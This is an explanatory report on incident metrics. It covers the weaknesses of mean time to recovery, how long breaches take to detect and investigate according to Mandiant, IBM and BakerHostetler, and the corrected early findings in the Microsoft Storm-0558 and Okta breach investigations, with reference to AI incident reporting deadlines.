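Many companies summarise their outages by mean time to recovery, the total duration divided by the number of incidents. (The R can also stand for repair, resolve or restore, and the abbreviation is MTTR in every case.) Nash traces the measure to manufacturing, where the same conveyor belt breaks in much the same way each time and a mechanic can predict how long it will take to mend. Software teams use it to judge whether they are getting faster. Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, concludes that it is poorly suited to this purpose. ("SRE" is site reliability engineering, Google's name for the work of keeping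 services running.)

Davidovič, who worked at Google, tested the measure with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random experiment many times on a computer and counts the results. According to Nash, he used incidents from Google and from companies' public status pages. Nash's slides reproduce three of the datasets, from companies that Davidovič did not name. Company A had 798 incidents (173 in 2019), Company B had 350 (103 in 2019), and Company C had 2,186 (609 in 2019).

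The experiment simulates buying a product that shortens incidents. It randomly splits a company's incidents into two halves, shortens every incident in one half by a fixed proportion, and compares the two averages, as a manager might compare the year before the purchase with the year after. Repeating this with new random splits shows how often the averages reveal an improvement that is known to be real.

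Average incident duration often did not reveal that incidents had become shorter. Nash repeated an earlier experiment on about 7,000 incidents from the VOID and reports that the average got longer in about a third of the simulations, although half of the incidents had been shortened. In other simulations, the improvement looked much bigger than it was. Nash's later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, described a version with a 10% cut in duration. Only one company, which had thousands of incidents, came close to detecting that cut reliably.

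This is less surprising given how widely durations vary in the two-hour example, where the standard deviation is about 18 hours, nearly three times the mean. By a rough calculation, with 100 incidents in each half, chance alone will typically move the two averages apart by around 40% of the mean. Even after a real improvement of 10%, the average will get worse in somewhat under 40% of comparisons. To get the direction right 95 times in 100, a company would need about 4,000 incidents in each half. At its 2019 rate, Company C would take thirteen years to collect them, and it would presumably have replaced most of the software by then.

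Averages can also change by chance alone. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* demonstrates this with invented data, drawing 25 incidents for each month from a power law whose true mean is 15 minutes. In the first year, the monthly averages looked excellent for two months and bad in the third, then improved steadily until the eighth and deteriorated sharply in the twelfth, although the underlying distribution never changed. The average was also below the true mean in at least eleven of the twelve months, because most months did not include one of the rare long incidents. A company with a short record can therefore easily believe that it recovers much faster than it does.

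Real records vary in a similar way. The *Incident Log* of the British Ministry of Justice's cloud platform team gives a mean time to resolve of 2 hours 36 minutes for the first quarter of 2020 and 7 hours 12 minutes for the second. One or two long incidents would be enough to explain the increase, though the team may have had a difficult spring. The log also gives a mean time to repair, which was 2 hours 49 minutes in the second quarter. Both measures are abbreviated to MTTR, so "the MTTR" for that quarter could mean either of two figures that differ by more than four hours.

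A single extreme outage barely affects the median, which makes it an obvious alternative to the mean. Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, gives an example of five incidents with a mean of 81 minutes, although four were resolved in under 45. If the next month has no serious incident, the mean falls by more than half even though nobody has become faster. Rootly recommends reporting the median together with the 90th percentile, the time within which 90% of incidents end, so that the long ones stay visible. Apache DevLake, a free tool for measuring software teams, now calculates MTTR as the median incident duration, according to its *DORA* page. An earlier version used the same abbreviation for the mean, so a team that upgraded might have seen its MTTR improve only because the calculation had changed.

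Nash isn't persuaded that medians solve the problem, and for small companies she seems to be right. In the two-hour example, a company would still need about 1,700 incidents on each side to detect a 10% improvement in the median 95 times in 100. That is less than half the number needed with the mean, but it would take Company C between five and six years. But if a company cut all its durations by 60%, 100 incidents on each side would be enough to show some improvement almost every time, with either the median or the mean.

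The critique applies most strongly to a team that looks at a few dozen incidents to see whether a modest change has helped. Outage records can still show that most outages end within hours and a few last for days, even if they can't reveal a 10% improvement. Surfing Complexity therefore seems to go too far in calling the metric useless forever, on the grounds that outages are too unpredictable for any average to describe. For setting a deadline, it would be more useful to count how many incidents pass 24 hours, 72 hours and 15 days without a known cause, since that count doesn't depend on how extreme the longest cases are. But somebody would have to record when the cause became known, and neither Google's published figures nor the VOID's durations include that time.

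### Whether AI tools speed up diagnosis

People still use mean time to recovery despite the criticism. In a podcast that Google (2026) recorded at SREcon Americas, a conference for reliability engineers, Colette Alexander complained that one of the talks had brought the metric back. Clint Byrum, her co-host on another podcast, said he had expected to hear it from vendors in the exhibition hall but not in a keynote.

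Vendors of AI tools do use mean time to recovery. Resolve AI, which sells an AI agent that investigates outages, advertises a 60% reduction at DataStax, a database company owned by IBM. A reduction that large would be very valuable, and it is large enough to measure. But the figure means little without the number of incidents before and after, since the average in Rootly's example fell by more than half when nothing had changed. Resolve AI also has an incentive to advertise the results of its most successful customer.

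This is also hard to treat as evidence about diagnosis. Resolve AI says that its agent gives everyone the same picture of an incident, which saves them messages and meetings. That could shorten an outage considerably without anyone finding the cause sooner. An agent might also explain a fault in minutes while the repair still took all night, as it did when Roblox's engineers had to rebuild their temporary data stores.

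Aldea's thesis measures accuracy directly, but on an easier task than diagnosing a live outage. GPT-4.1 Mini had to extract the root cause, triggering change, impact, severity and remedy from finished reports, and it agreed with human labels more than 80% of the time. The reports already contained the answers, whereas an agent working during an outage has to choose between several plausible explanations, and some of the evidence may be missing. Newer models are far more capable than GPT-4.1 Mini, so the figure is a poor guide to how well a current agent would do at either task.

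Older kinds of automation have a mixed record. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) examined 189 reports from the VOID of incidents involving automated systems such as load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. People had to intervene in 75% of these incidents. This figure probably makes automation look worse than it is, because companies are unlikely to publish reports about failures that their software repaired by itself. Nash also found that automation could detect a problem, contribute to it, help to solve it or get in the way of the repair.

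A convincing test of AI diagnosis would randomly assign real incidents to engineers with and without an agent, and record how long each group took to name a cause that later proved correct. Correctness matters because Roblox's engineers had a plausible explanation by the first evening and were still wrong a day and a half later. An agent that produced plausible but wrong explanations faster would shorten the time to a first answer, but could lengthen the outage if the engineers believed them.

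## How long breaches take to identify and contain

When a website goes down, its operator usually finds out within minutes. A database keeps working after an intruder copies it, so a breach can go unnoticed for months. Two widely quoted reports from 2026 give very different figures. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days. IBM's annual survey gives a mean of 247 days, 183 to identify a breach and 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

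Reporting deadlines start at discovery, so a developer that took 183 days to notice a breach would still have the full 72 hours or 15 days to report it. But after 90 days, organisations commonly delete the records that show how an intruder got in, so the developer might have much less evidence to work with.

### Why the two figures differ

Mandiant, part of Google Cloud, investigates break-ins for the affected organisations. Its report is based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Dwell time ends at detection, so Mandiant's 14 days should be compared with IBM's 183 days to identify a breach, which is still thirteen times as long.

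Part of the difference arises because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median, and a few very long intrusions raise a mean but barely affect a median. BakerHostetler's *2026 Data Security Incident Response Report* (2026) gives a median time to discovery of 3 days and a mean of 29 for the more than 1,250 incidents the law firm handled in 2025. If Mandiant's cases were as skewed, their mean would be about 135 days (14 × 29/3), which would explain most of the gap.

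IBM's use of a mean rather than a median probably doesn't fully explain its high figure. BakerHostetler's 29 days and IBM's 183 are both means, for incidents in nearly the same twelve months, and one is still six times the other. IBM's figure has also been too steady to depend on a few extreme cases. *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) shows that the mean time to identify stayed between 181 and 212 days in every edition from 2017, although IBM studies a different group of organisations each time. If identification times followed a lognormal distribution with a median of 14 days and a mean of 183, chance alone could easily move the mean of 600 breaches by 50 days from one year to the next. Unless IBM discards extreme answers, most of its organisations probably reported delays of months.

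The two companies also study different breaches in different ways. Mandiant reconstructs what the intruder did from technical evidence. IBM relies on the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which interviewed 3,470 people at 600 breached organisations for the 2025 edition. About half of those breaches came from human error or IT failure, which Mandiant's figures on targeted attacks would not cover. IBM excludes very small and very large breaches, and those it kept ranged from 2,960 to 113,620 records. A company that caught an intruder on the first day, before any records were at risk, could be in Mandiant's sample but probably not in IBM's.

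IBM warns that its sampling was not scientific and that nobody should calculate margins of error from it. It believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, which would presumably find breaches sooner than most, so 183 days could be too low. The total in the 2026 edition, which covers 602 organisations, is six days longer than the year before, though in a sample like this such a small change is weak evidence. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) calls the increase the first after five consecutive years of improvement, but IBM's figures were identical in 2022 and 2023.

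Ransomware does not seem to explain Mandiant's lower figure. Criminals who lock or steal data and demand payment have to announce themselves, and they informed the victim in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, compared with 14% of all its cases. But ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026), while 39% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 survey reported an attack of this kind. IBM's sample seems to contain more ransomware, yet its times are much longer.

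Breaches disclosed by the attacker can also take months to identify. In IBM's 2025 edition, they took a mean of 183 days to identify, eleven more than those the organisation's own security team found. But Mandiant's median for such cases in 2024 was 5 days (Google Cloud, 2025). Criminals who encrypt a company's files reveal themselves at once, but those who only steal data can wait. In September 2025 a group emailed users of Oracle's business software saying it had stolen their documents. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant found evidence of successful break-ins from as early as August.

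Other security companies' figures also depend heavily on whose breaches they count. According to Black Hat MEA's *Detection at dusk* (2025), the security company Sophos found a median of 11.5 days for intrusions without ransomware at organisations that had called it for help. Among customers whose systems Sophos was already monitoring, the median was one day. Monitoring presumably helps, but monitored customers may also be more careful in other ways. All of these companies sell help with breaches, and a regulator that collected the start and discovery dates of every reported breach would have a better sample than any of them.

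### Mandiant's median since 2011

Mandiant's median dwell time has fallen sharply since 2011, when it was 416 days, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021). The figures for 2014 and for 2018 to 2021 come from SoS-VO's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact*, the 2022 figure from Reed (2023), and the rest from SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

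| Year | Median dwell time in days |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2015 | 146 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 56 |
| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2022 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

Not all of the figures cover calendar years. Mandiant's 2020 figure covers October 2019 to September 2020, according to an announcement that Cybertzar reposted.

Mandiant attributed the fall to 24 days partly to better detection and partly to a surge in ransomware and other extortion, as Israel Defense's *Even now, it might take you weeks, at least* reported. Such a surge can lower the median sharply even if investigators find quiet intruders no sooner. Suppose an investigator handles seven quiet intrusions, which last 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 120 and 200 days. The median is 60 days. If the next year brings the same seven plus six ransomware cases that each last 5 days, the median drops to 10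 days. The mean falls much less, from 76 days to 43.

IBM's survey is some evidence that this happened on a large scale. Mandiant's median fell by 82% between 2018 and 2025, while IBM's mean time to identify a breach fell by only 11%, from 206 days to 183, between its 2019 and 2026 editions. A fall in the median is weak evidence that long intrusions have become rare, though detection may well have improved a great deal at the kind of organisation that hires Mandiant.

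The recent rise to 14 days may also come from a change in the mix of cases. Mandiant attributes it largely to espionage and to North Koreans who get remote IT jobs under false identities. The median dwell time was 122 days for each. Espionage involves no ransom note to alert the victim, and the North Korean workers have valid passwords and real jobs, so they look much like other employees.

In 2025, organisations found the first evidence of a breach themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party, such as the police or another company, notified them in 34% of cases, and the attacker did so in the remaining 14%. According to Help Net Security, the median time to discovery was 9 days when organisations found the breach themselves and 25 days when someone else told them, up from 11 days the year before. Google Cloud had put the previous year's figure for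 outside notification at 26 days, but it counted notifications from attackers separately. Help Net Security's 11-day figure probably includes them. If so, its 25-day figure does too, and the median for third-party notifications alone would be even longer.

### From discovery to a finished investigation

BakerHostetler's figures come closest to a time to diagnosis, because they include how long the forensic investigation took. This is the technical work of finding out how an intruder got in, what the intruder did and which data were exposed. The times are in days:

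| Stage | Median, all incidents | Mean, all incidents | Mean, network intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of incident to discovery | 3 | 29 | 22 |
| Discovery to containment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Forensic investigation | 23 | 31 | 28 |
| Discovery to notification | 59 | 62 | 56 |

The typical organisation discovered and contained the incident on the same day, then spent more than three weeks investigating it. Containment is a form of mitigation and, like a rollback, often requires little understanding of what happened. A security team can disconnect a server or reset a password without knowing how the intruder gained access.

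IBM reports a much longer mean containment time than BakerHostetler, 64 days compared with 3. A 72-hour deadline expires about 5% of the way through those 64 days, and a 15-day deadline about 23% of the way through. But IBM appears to include more in this stage. Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach* (2025) describes IBM's measure as including the time to restore services, which can take weeks after the intruder has gone. That may explain some of the difference between the two means, though hardly all of it. Neither company's containment figure measures how long it took to understand the cause.

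The 23-day median is a better guide for that. A 72-hour deadline falls 13% of the way through an investigation of that length, and a 15-day deadline 65%. BakerHostetler's figure covers only the investigation, so the time from discovery may be somewhat longer if the victim takes a few days to hire investigators.

Investigations also vary much less in length than the delay before discovery, since their mean of 31 days is not far above the median. If we assume their lengths follow a lognormal curve with this mean and median, about 29% finish within 15 days and fewer than 1% within 72 hours. By contrast, more than 99% of the outages in the earlier example were over within 72 hours, although engineers may not have explained them all by then.

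A breached company can learn the main cause before its investigators finish. If an employee remembers typing a password into a fake login page, the company may know by the first afternoon how the intruder got in, and investigators spend the remaining three weeks finding out what the intruder accessed or changed. The company could then state the cause correctly in a report at 72 hours but say little about the damage.

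Early statements can also be wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *cyber incident response 10 lessons learned from thousands of breaches* lists two common errors: confirming containment before the forensic investigators can support it, and declaring too early that no data were affected. Some of the same-day containments BakerHostetler reported may have been less complete than they seemed. Investigators of the Storm-0558 intrusion at Microsoft and of a breach at Okta, a login provider, had to correct their first findings.

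A victim of state-backed intruders may have to finish much of the diagnosis before attempting containment. The intruders often have several ways back into the network. If the victim closes one, they learn they have been detected and may respond by stealing a large amount of data or cutting connections to important systems. BakerHostetler therefore advises victims to find every foothold first, then remove them all at once or as nearly so as possible. It expects such an investigation to last two months or longer, more than double the usual time for ransomware, so a 15-day report would go out while the intruder was still inside.

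Discovery has sped up more than investigation in recent years. In BakerHostetler's cases, the median time to discovery fell from 13 days in 2021 to 3 in 2025. The median investigation time fell from 30 days to 23 over the same period, and it has not been below 23 days in any year since 2018. A developer that improves its monitoring will therefore start the countdown to its legal deadline sooner, but won't necessarily know much more when the deadline arrives.

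Notification takes longer still, with a median of 59 days after discovery. Only 38% of the incidents in BakerHostetler's data led to any notification. A company may need to go through the stolen files to work out whose information they contain, and which laws or contracts require it to notify those people. The 59 days therefore reflect legal work and document review more than the search for a technical cause, so they are a poor estimate of time to diagnosis.

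### When the logs run out

Investigators reconstruct an intrusion mostly from logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logins and file transfers. Organisations delete old logs to save space, and 90 days is a standard period to keep them. That is long enough for most of Mandiant's cases, in which the median intrusion lasted 14 days, but some intrusions last far longer.

BRICKSTORM is a hidden program that gives intruders a way back into a network. In the cases where Mandiant found it, the average dwell time was 393 days. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intrusion of that length would have no record of the first 303 days, including the day the intruder arrived. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that such organisations cannot see how the intruder got in or the full extent of the intrusion. Investigating for longer would not help, because the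 deleted logs cannot be recovered.

Espionage intrusions in general go undetected for a median of 122 days, so more than half began before the earliest entries in a 90-day log. Mandiant recommends keeping administrative logs from network devices for at least a year. A year of logs would cover most intrusions but would be four weeks too short for the average BRICKSTORM case.

Intruders also prefer machines that record little. Routers and the devices that let staff connect from home usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, and they have little storage. Some malicious programs on these devices exist only in memory, so restarting the device can destroy the evidence, although a restart is often a sensible first step in an ordinary outage. Some intruders also erase logs and disguise their changes to files. According to Mandiant, a victim that can't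 prove what happened may have to assume and disclose the worst case.

Missing evidence is probably one reason so many investigations end without finding a cause. BakerHostetler lists the root cause as unknown in 34% of network intrusions and 19% of all incidents. By "root cause" the firm mostly means how the attacker got in, such as through a phishing email or an unpatched flaw. That is easier to establish than why the flaw was there or why one stolen password gave access to so much of the network. In about a third of intrusions, the root cause was still unknown after the investigation, so a longer deadline would have made no difference.

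By contrast, the ticket seller's silent fault went undiscovered for five weeks, but the delay added only about an hour to the search for its cause because the company could still test every version of its software. Late discovery makes diagnosis little harder if the evidence survives. If the evidence expires after 90 days, a failure that might be easy to explain when found on day 80 may be impossible to explain when found on day 100.

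### Whether hidden adversaries explain the delay

Breaches may be a poor guide to AI failures because intruders hide. They use stolen passwords, imitate ordinary administrators and wipe logs, which software faults don't do. If hiding explains most of the delay, breach statistics are of little use for estimating how long it takes to find a fault in a model.

IBM's survey allows a rough test because it times accidental breaches separately. These are the means from the IBM report of 2025, in days:

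| Cause of breach | To identify | To contain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider error | 162 | 51 | 213 |
| System error | 167 | 49 | 216 |
| Phishing | 192 | 62 | 254 |
| Malicious insider | 194 | 66 | 260 |
| Supplier or vendor compromise | 196 | 71 | 267 |

The best way to estimate how much concealment adds is to compare malicious insiders with insiders who meant no harm, since both already have access and differ mainly in intent. Breaches by malicious insiders took 260 days to identify and contain, 47 days longer than the 213 for other insiders. On these figures, concealment accounts for less than a fifth of the time taken to deal with a malicious insider.

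This evidence is only moderately convincing, because IBM's means vary surprisingly little from one cause to another, and people asked months later when a breach began may give rough answers that blur real differences. Still, it makes sense that accidents take a long time to find. If an employee leaves a database open to the internet, everything keeps working and no customer sees an error, as with a silent software fault. Discovery is slow in both cases because there is no symptom, which can happen with or without an adversary.

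The objection is stronger for what happens after discovery. An intruder who notices an investigation may move elsewhere, a problem that a developer investigating a faulty model does not normally face. The developer can also rerun the model on the same inputs, if it has kept both, which investigators cannot do with a break-in. The two-month investigations of state-backed intruders, where containment has to wait, are therefore a poor guide to ordinary model faults.

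Missing logs are a problem even when there is no attacker. Suppose the ticket company keeps its chat assistant's conversations for 90 days and learns after five months that the assistant has been promising refunds. It can still test the current model, but it can't look up when the promises began or what customers had written before the first one, because those conversations have been deleted.

As with breaches, outsiders may discover an AI failure first. Customers, researchers or journalists may notice a model's behaviour before the developer does, usually from only a few examples. The developer then has to start its investigation from an incomplete account, and a legal deadline may start then too. Investigations are also harder when other companies hold the evidence. A quarter of BakerHostetler's incidents occurred at a vendor, and breaches through suppliers took the longest of any cause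 in IBM's survey. An AI developer that rents its computers or buys its training data may likewise have to ask another company for the records it needs.

The objection does not apply to AI incidents that are themselves breaches. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes some cases of unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a thief has good reason to hide. According to Baker Donelson, attacks on AI systems made up 21% of the breaches in IBM's 2026 survey, up from 13% a year earlier. SecureWorld notes that the most common causes were familiar ones, such as compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud services. Investigators need the same logs as in any other break-in, and they face the same risk that the logs no longer exist.

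## Two breach investigations whose first findings had to be corrected

In the autumn of 2023, Microsoft and Okta each announced that they had finished investigating a breach, and both later had to correct their findings. Microsoft had explained how intruders stole one of its keys, but had no direct evidence for this explanation. Okta had wrongly told nearly all of its customers that its breach did not affect them. Neither company had rushed to publish. Microsoft published its account 82 days after it learned of the intrusion, and Okta published its own 35 days after a customer first warned it.

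### The signing key

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with links to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, the group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to Beijing. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that reviewed major breaches.

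The group did not need anyone's password. When people log in to their email, a login server gives their browser a token, a small piece of data that the mail server accepts as proof of who they are. The login server signs each token with a secret number, the signing key, which Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* compares to a seal of validity. Because other servers can check the signature without consulting a list of genuine tokens, a thief who has the key can make a token for any user that the mail server will accept.

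The stolen key should not have opened the mailboxes of governments and companies, which use different keys. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this. The key worked because the mail system's developers assumed that a shared software library checked which kind of key had signed a token, but the library did not.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first. It paid for a premium version of Microsoft's service that logs access to mailboxes, and its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual entries. They saw anomalies on 15 June, and the alert went off the next day. It had given false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft that same day. By then the group had been reading email for at least a month.

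Microsoft initially assumed that the group had stolen passwords or taken over people's devices, as intruders usually do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent the first two days of its own investigation fruitlessly collecting victims' devices to look for stolen tokens. On 26 June, Microsoft discovered that the group was using tokens signed with the 2016 key but not issued by Microsoft's login system. Its staff worked overnight, and by the end of 27 June they were highly confident that the group was forging tokens with a stolen key.

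After Microsoft cancelled the key, the group tried and failed to make new tokens, then turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. This was good evidence that Microsoft had understood the method, much like Cloudflare's successful test of an older file. (The Board dates the cancellation to 24 June, two days before the discovery that should have prompted it, so one of the dates may be wrong.) Microsoft had diagnosed how the group was reading email within about 11 days of the State Department's call, but it still had to find out how the group got the key.

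### The crash dump that Microsoft never found

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses and assigned a team to each. The hypotheses included an insider who stole the key while Microsoft was creating it and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. When Microsoft disclosed the intrusion on 11 July, it said the group had forged tokens with one of Microsoft's keys. A week later, Microsoft still could not say how the group had acquired the key, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks*.

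Microsoft published its explanation on 6 September in *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023). The system that signs consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its state, called a crash dump. Crash dumps should leave out secrets, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the exact timing of events) had allowed the key into this one. Engineers then moved the crash dump to an internet-connected network to investigate the crash, not realising it contained the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the crash dump. Microsoft wrote that it no longer had logs that could show the theft, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

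Microsoft had never found a crash dump that contained the key, though a reader would naturally assume it had. It had only worked out that such a leak was technically possible.

Microsoft knew that Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's account in 2021, the only other time it had detected the group in its network. The group could plausibly have found the key through that account, but it could also have stolen it at any other time since 2016. To settle the matter, Microsoft would have needed the crash dump or a record of someone copying the key. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep such records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards, which for this key would have meant going back seven years.

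Microsoft realised soon after publication that its account was inaccurate and told the Board in November, but did not correct the public version until 12 March 2024, 188 days after the original. In the correction, Microsoft admitted that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It also corrected its account of the race condition, which had affected whether the dump could leave the secure system rather than whether the key was in it. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left the secure system through operational errors and that the group had obtained it through the engineer's account. When the Board completed its review later that month, it found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

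### The wrong log entries at Okta

Okta manages logins for more than 18,000 organisations. When a customer has a technical problem, Okta's support staff may ask for a recording of the customer's browser session. The recording can include the token that keeps the customer logged in, so anyone who opens the file before the token expires can take over the session. An intruder had access to Okta's support system, where customers uploaded these files, from 28 September to 17 October 2023.

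Okta's customers noticed signs of the breach before Okta did. On 29 September, 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported that someone had used an employee's account to request a list of its Okta administrators. The employee had recently uploaded a recording to Okta. But according to Sanabria's *Five Lessons Learned From Okta's Support Site Breach*, Okta's logs had no record of its support staff opening the file before the attack, so 1Password suspected a fault on its own side. Okta also thought malware or phishing at 1Password was the most likely explanation.

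Three days later, the security company BeyondTrust caught someone using one of its administrators' sessions within 30 minutes of the administrator uploading a recording. BeyondTrust warned Okta the same day and, after ruling out its own systems, asked Okta on 3 October to pass the matter to its security team (BeyondTrust, 2023). It explained its suspicions again in calls on 11 and 13 October. Okta's deputy security chief later told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company at first did not believe the alert resulted from a breach of its own systems.

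Okta's investigators saw no suspicious downloads in the logs for 14 days because they were looking for the wrong kind of entry. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), written by Okta's security chief, explains that when someone opens a file from within a support case, the system records an event linked to that case. When they use the "Files" tab instead, it records a different type of event under a different number. The investigators searched the support cases, but the intruder had used the tab. The apparent lack of suspicious downloads made it easier to believe that the problem lay with the customers.

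On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta an internet address that the intruder had used. Okta searched for that address and on 16 October found the unfamiliar events and the service account responsible for them, which was meant for software rather than a person. An employee had saved the account's password to a personal Google account while using a work laptop. Okta thinks the intruder probably got the password by compromising that Google account or one of the employee's own devices. Okta disabled the service account on 17 October, confirmed the breach to customers on 19 October and announced it publicly the next day.

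### From 134 customers to nearly all of them

Okta's public announcement, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023), said that customers who had not heard from Okta faced no impact on their Okta environment or support tickets. On 3 November Okta said it had completed its investigation and found that the intruder had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total, and had used stolen tokens to take over the sessions of five of them.

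On 29 November Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of everyone who used its support system. Axios reported in *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%* (2023) that this affected nearly all of Okta's customers. The main exceptions were customers with strict US government security requirements, who had a separate support system.

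Okta had underestimated how many people were listed in a report that the intruder ran on 28 September, the first day of the intrusion. Its investigators had generated their own copy with filters on, so it listed far fewer people. When they later recreated the intruder's reports by hand, they noticed that the file the intruder had downloaded was larger than theirs, because the intruder had run the report without filters. The Record asked why Okta had not considered this at first, but a spokesperson did not answer (*Okta security breach affected all customer support system users*).

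This part of the breach was much less harmful than the stolen tokens. For 99.6% of the people in the report, the only contact details were a name and an email address, according to TechTarget's *Okta*, although KrebsOnSecurity (2023) puts the share at nearly 97%. But many of them were administrators who controlled their companies' logins, so the list would be useful for phishing. Okta said that an outside forensic firm later confirmed the expanded findings and found no further malicious activity.

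### A mistaken cause and an underestimated scope

Microsoft was wrong about the cause but roughly right about the scope, since its count of victims did not change after September. Okta badly underestimated the scope, though its final explanation of the cause has held up.

Investigators tend to underestimate scope because they usually count only the victims they have found, and further searches can only raise that number. Microsoft made smaller errors of this kind early on. It told British authorities about three affected accounts and later found more. It also told the US Commerce Department that intruders had taken its data on 21 June, but logs later showed that they had first got in on 6 June.

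A company can instead start with the maximum number of customers who might be affected and reduce it as the investigation proceeds. Okta had done this a year earlier, after an intruder broke into Sitel, a contractor that provided some of its customer support. Okta (2022) identified 366 customers whose accounts any Sitel support engineer had accessed over five days, and notified all of them. The final investigation found that the intruder had controlled one computer for 25 minutes and accessed two customers' accounts. Okta had alarmed 364 customers unnecessarily, but it hadn't told any affected customer that they were safe. It later said it wanted to be able to report "actual impact, rather than potential impact", but when it tried to do so in 2023, its figure was far too low.

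Okta could correct its count by searching further because the evidence still existed. The investigators knew the size of the intruder's file and needed to compare it with the size of their own. Microsoft no longer had the logs it needed, so it could have avoided its error only by saying more clearly that it was guessing.

### Accurate reports at 72 hours and 15 days

The deadlines in California's and New York's laws on AI incidents are a useful test for both breaches, although the laws would not have covered either one. For Okta, the result depends heavily on whether the deadline is counted from 1Password's warning or from Okta's own discovery of the intruder's account.

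| Start of the clock | Accurate report at 72 hours | Accurate report at 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 16 June: the State Department calls | Intruders have read email in six State Department accounts, and there is at least one victim in Britain. Microsoft does not know how they got in. | Intruders forged tokens with a stolen key. Microsoft has cancelled the key but does not know how they got it, and it is still identifying victims. |
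| Okta, 29 September: 1Password's warning | Two customers have reported attacks on their Okta accounts. Okta does not know the cause. | Three customers have reported attacks. One believes that Okta's support system is the source, and Okta has not ruled this out. |
| Okta, 16 October: Okta finds the account | An intruder has used a stolen password to read customers' support files. Okta has disabled the account and is still counting the customers affected. | The password probably leaked through an employee's personal Google account or device. At least 134 customers are affected, and Okta has not fully checked which reports the intruder downloaded. |

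A report from Microsoft at 15 days would have been more accurate than the one it published at 82 days. It would have explained how the group read the email and admitted that nobody knew how the group got the key, which was still unknown nine months later.

The two possible starting dates for Okta are 17 days apart, so a 15-day deadline counted from 1Password's warning would have expired before Okta found the intruder. BeyondTrust's warning of 3 October might have been enough to start the deadline period under New York's reasonable-belief rule, while Okta could have argued under California's rule that it discovered the incident only on 16 October. Even counted from that later date, Okta took 44 days to announce the full scope.

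### Whether to name a cause early

The best reason to publish early findings about the cause is that other organisations can use them to protect themselves. In July 2023, *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online*, from the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, described the log entries that had exposed Storm-0558 so that others could look for the same thing. Organisations could follow that advice without knowing how the group had stolen the key. Okta's announcement of 20 October listed 23 internet addresses for customers to search for in their own logs. Okta had found the intruder only because BeyondTrust shared an address of this kind.

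Waiting for certainty can also cause harm. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA about Storm-0558 because it did not yet know the root cause, and CISA eventually approached Microsoft. If Okta had warned customers in early October that someone might be reading their support files, customers could have removed the tokens from any further files before uploading them. The Record reports that Cloudflare, another victim, criticised Okta for leaving the intruder in its systems for two weeks after BeyondTrust's warning. According to TechTarget's *1Password stops attack linked to Okta breach*, Cloudflare detected an attack on 18 October, a day after Okta cancelled the stolen tokens it knew about. Okta's logs were missing the intruder's final hours, and it didn't find and cancel the remaining tokens until 19 October.

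An early theory can waste investigators' time, as it did when British officials collected phones that had nothing to do with the breach. A wrong explanation can also become accepted as fact. Microsoft had called the crash dump the most probable explanation, but TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* presented it as what had happened, and Computer Weekly reported that Microsoft had discovered how the group began its campaign. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, were more sceptical. Their *Storm-0558 Update* praised Microsoft's openness but said the new account raised as many questions as it answered.

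The Board objected most strongly to the delay in correcting the account. It considered losing a key by unknown means far more serious than losing one by known means, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness. Microsoft had written that it had fixed the faults described in its crash-dump explanation, so customers could reasonably have concluded that nobody could steal a key that way again. They were judging the safety of Microsoft's cloud on an explanation that the company no longer stood by. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed. Microsoft published the correction only after the Board repeatedly asked about it. The Board listed the delay among its seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

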